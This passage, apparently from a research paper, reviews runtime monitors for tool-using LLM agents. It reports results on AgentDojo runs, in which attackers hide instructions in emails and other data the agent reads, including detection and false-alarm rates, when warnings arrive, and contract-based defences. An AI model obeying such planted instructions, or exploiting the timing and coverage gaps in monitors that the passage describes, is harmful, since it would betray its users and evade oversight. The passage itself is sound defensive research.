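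*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested rules on traces that lacked the facts the rules needed. The researchers replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. The five rules had the form "no risky action without an earlier approval", one for each class of action, such as payments or deletions. The monitor flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so every risky action broke a rule, and the temporal part of the rules never affected the verdict. In the banking tasks, where payments are routine, the monitor flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

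Whether stopping the run would have helped depends partly on when the first warning came. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, it came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7% it came only at that call, and in the rest there was no warning. When the warning came only at the final call, a gate that checks calls before they run could still have blocked the call, but a person reading the warnings afterwards could not.

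Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs, with far fewer false alarms. On GPT-4o, their contracts reduced the success rate of the main attack from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer task. But the contracts relied on the benchmark's record of each task's legitimate recipients and targets, which an operator would seldom have.

None of these results compares two verdict domains on the same agent runs, and most of the rules tested could not have revealed a difference between domains. For example, "No deployment without an earlier approval" is a safety rule without a next operator, so a monitor reports a violation at the same step whether it uses LTL₃, RV-LTL or the finite-trace domain. A gate that blocks on violations therefore makes the same decisions with any of them. A useful comparison would need rules like P2, which can leave a required action outstanding, and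 traces that record why each run ended.
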